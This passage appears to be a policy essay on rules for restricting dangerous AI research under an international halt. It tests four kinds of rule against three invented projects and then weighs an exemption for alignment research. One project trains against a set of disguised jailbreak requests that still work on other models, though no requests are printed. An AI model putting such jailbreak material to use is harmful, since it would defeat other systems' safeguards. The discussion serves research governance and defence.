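Journals have a small part in the biology policy. The U.S. Government suggests that editors could review manuscripts on potentially dangerous research more strictly, and a project's safety plan can include warning a journal before submission. Many AI researchers post their papers and code online, so the work would often already be public by the time an editor reviewed it.

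### Three projects under four rules

The rules in these documents rely on four kinds of evidence: what researchers say their work is for, what it does to a model, which technique it uses, and what harm its results could do. Three invented projects show how the verdicts differ depending on the evidence used. The comparison assumes everyone agrees that the rules should stop only research that would greatly speed up dangerous general-purpose AI or directly help people do serious harm.

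The first team has built an interpretability tool that detects when a model is about to ignore an instruction. Its report also explains how to find the parts of a network that contribute nothing to its performance. A developer who left these out could train an equally capable model with a fifth of the computing power, a saving that would otherwise take about a year and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress.

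Another team has an RLVR method that raises a general-purpose model's success rate on programming problems from 40% to 55%, with one attempt per problem, and produces similar gains in mathematics. The remaining team uses adversarial training against jailbreaks. It trains a model on 10,000 disguised harmful requests, which reduces the share the model answers from 30% to 3% and lowers its scores on ordinary tests by one point. The team plans to publish the requests, many of which still work on other companies' models.

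| Rule | Interpretability tool | RLVR method | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose: exempt safety work, restrict the rest | Exempt | Restricted | Exempt |
| Measured effect: restrict gains of five points or more in general ability | Exempt | Restricted | Exempt |
| Listed technique: restrict new ways of training general-purpose models | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted |
| Hazard of the result: restrict whatever could foreseeably do great harm | Restrict only the saving in computing power | Restricted | Restrict only the list of requests |

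**Stated purpose.** This rule wrongly exempts the interpretability team's large saving in computing power, because the team honestly regards its work as safety research. It wrongly restricts a railway company that uses RLVR to train a small model to draw up timetables, because the company doesn't claim to be working on safety. Researchers can also easily relabel their work, so the rule would favour those who present it best. The RLVR team, for example, could add some problems about obeying word limits, call the result "verifiable instruction-following", and apply again.

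A rule based on measured effect would not restrict the interpretability tool. The tool only reads a model's internal activity, so comparing the model before and after would show no gain, however much other people could do with the report. The rule can also restrict good safety work. If the adversarial training also stopped the model from refusing harmless chemistry questions, its test scores might rise by six points, which would be enough to restrict the project.

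Researchers could get around this rule by choosing which measurements to report. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR can raise a model's success rate when it gets one attempt at a problem and lower it when it gets hundreds. A team that reported only the second result could truthfully say that its method had reduced the model's abilities. A benchmark's capabilities correlation wouldn't reveal this selective reporting, because it compares different models. Regulators would have to choose the tests and the number of attempts in advance, and run the tests themselves.

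**Listed technique.** Inspectors can check compliance with this rule by reading code. But the list treats adversarial training like any other new training method, so the rule stops a defence that doesn't make any model more capable. It also misses the saving in computing power, because interpretability isn't on the list. The RLVR team could easily avoid the rule by having the model write a hundred answers to each problem, keeping those that pass the check, and training the model to imitate them. This is ordinary fine-tuning, so inspectors would find no reinforcement learning algorithm, and it would probably achieve a good part of the same gain. If the regulators added this method to the list, they would also restrict thousands of harmless projects that use it.

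**Hazard of the result.** Only this rule can separate the useful part of a project from the dangerous part. The interpretability team could publish its detector but withhold the finding about saving computing power, and the adversarial training team could release its method and show the requests only to the companies whose models are vulnerable. But this works only if a reviewer notices the danger. If the interpretability team mentioned the idle parts of the network in an appendix, without calculating how much computing power a developer could save, a tired reviewer might exempt the whole report.

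Even good reviewers will also restrict a lot of harmless work. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 90% of those and wrongly restrict 5% of the others. They would restrict 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. Nearly three quarters of the restricted projects would be harmless.

People can get around a hazard rule by dividing a project into parts that each look harmless. For example, one group could publish the programming problems, another the automatic checker and a third the training code. The draft agreement forbids member states to assist, fund, host or teach prohibited research, so that each government stays responsible if the work is spread over several countries. It would still be difficult to show that three groups who never met were working on one project.

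Using two of the rules in sequence would avoid some of these errors. A list of techniques could determine which projects need review, since inspectors can check it easily, and reviewers could then decide which projects to restrict based on hazard. Adversarial training would be reviewed but mostly left unrestricted. The biology policy similarly requires review for a broad category of research and prohibits a narrower one, although it defines both by risk. The list would still miss the interpretability tool, so at least some unlisted projects would need random checks, as the biology policy allows when researchers answer "no".

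### Whether to exempt safety research

The argument for exempting alignment research from a halt is that restricting it would prolong the halt, and a longer halt has more chances to fail. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, so rules that slow those researchers also delay the end of the halt. Suppose that alignment would take 20 years with full freedom and 40 under heavy restrictions, and that the agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. It would have a 54% chance of lasting 20 years, but only a 30% chance of lasting 40.

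Opponents can answer with a similar calculation. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort (a crude assumption), then at 10% algorithms would take about 42 years, instead of 4.2, to become a hundred times as efficient. An exemption that let a third of the old progress continue, labelled as safety research, would shorten this to less than 13 years. The limits on computation would then fail well before the 20 years were up, so alignment research, though freer, wouldn't have the time it needs.

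Both calculations use invented or speculative inputs, but they show what the disagreement depends on. An exemption is worth having if it speeds up alignment a lot and allows little general progress. People who think alignment mostly needs experiments on ever more capable models will doubt that the second condition can hold. Those who expect the answers to come from theory or from studying existing models have more reason for optimism.

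The other objection to an exemption is that companies would exploit it. If safety were the only permitted reason to train a better model, anyone who wanted to train one would have an incentive to call it safety work. Companies have the staff and money to describe nearly any project that way, and they wouldn't always have to lie, since real alignment work such as RLHF can also make a product easier to sell.

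A defender can reply that this objection applies to exempting research by its label, and that an exemption could instead cover activities inspectors can recognise, such as testing an existing model, examining its internal activity, or training small models in a monitored facility. Governments could also approve research and its publication separately. The draft agreement already allows for this, since research in its controlled class can continue while officials monitor it, and Scher lists review before publication as a possible check.

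This version also has drawbacks. It favours people with access to a monitored facility, and it gives officials a say over findings that might embarrass a government or a large company. It would still handle the three projects fairly well. The interpretability team could finish its tool, and reviewers could stop the saving in computing power from being published. The adversarial training team could develop its defence on small models while it applied to use the method on a large one. The RLVR team would gain nothing by calling its method safety research, because the exemption would depend on where the team worked and what it did to the model.
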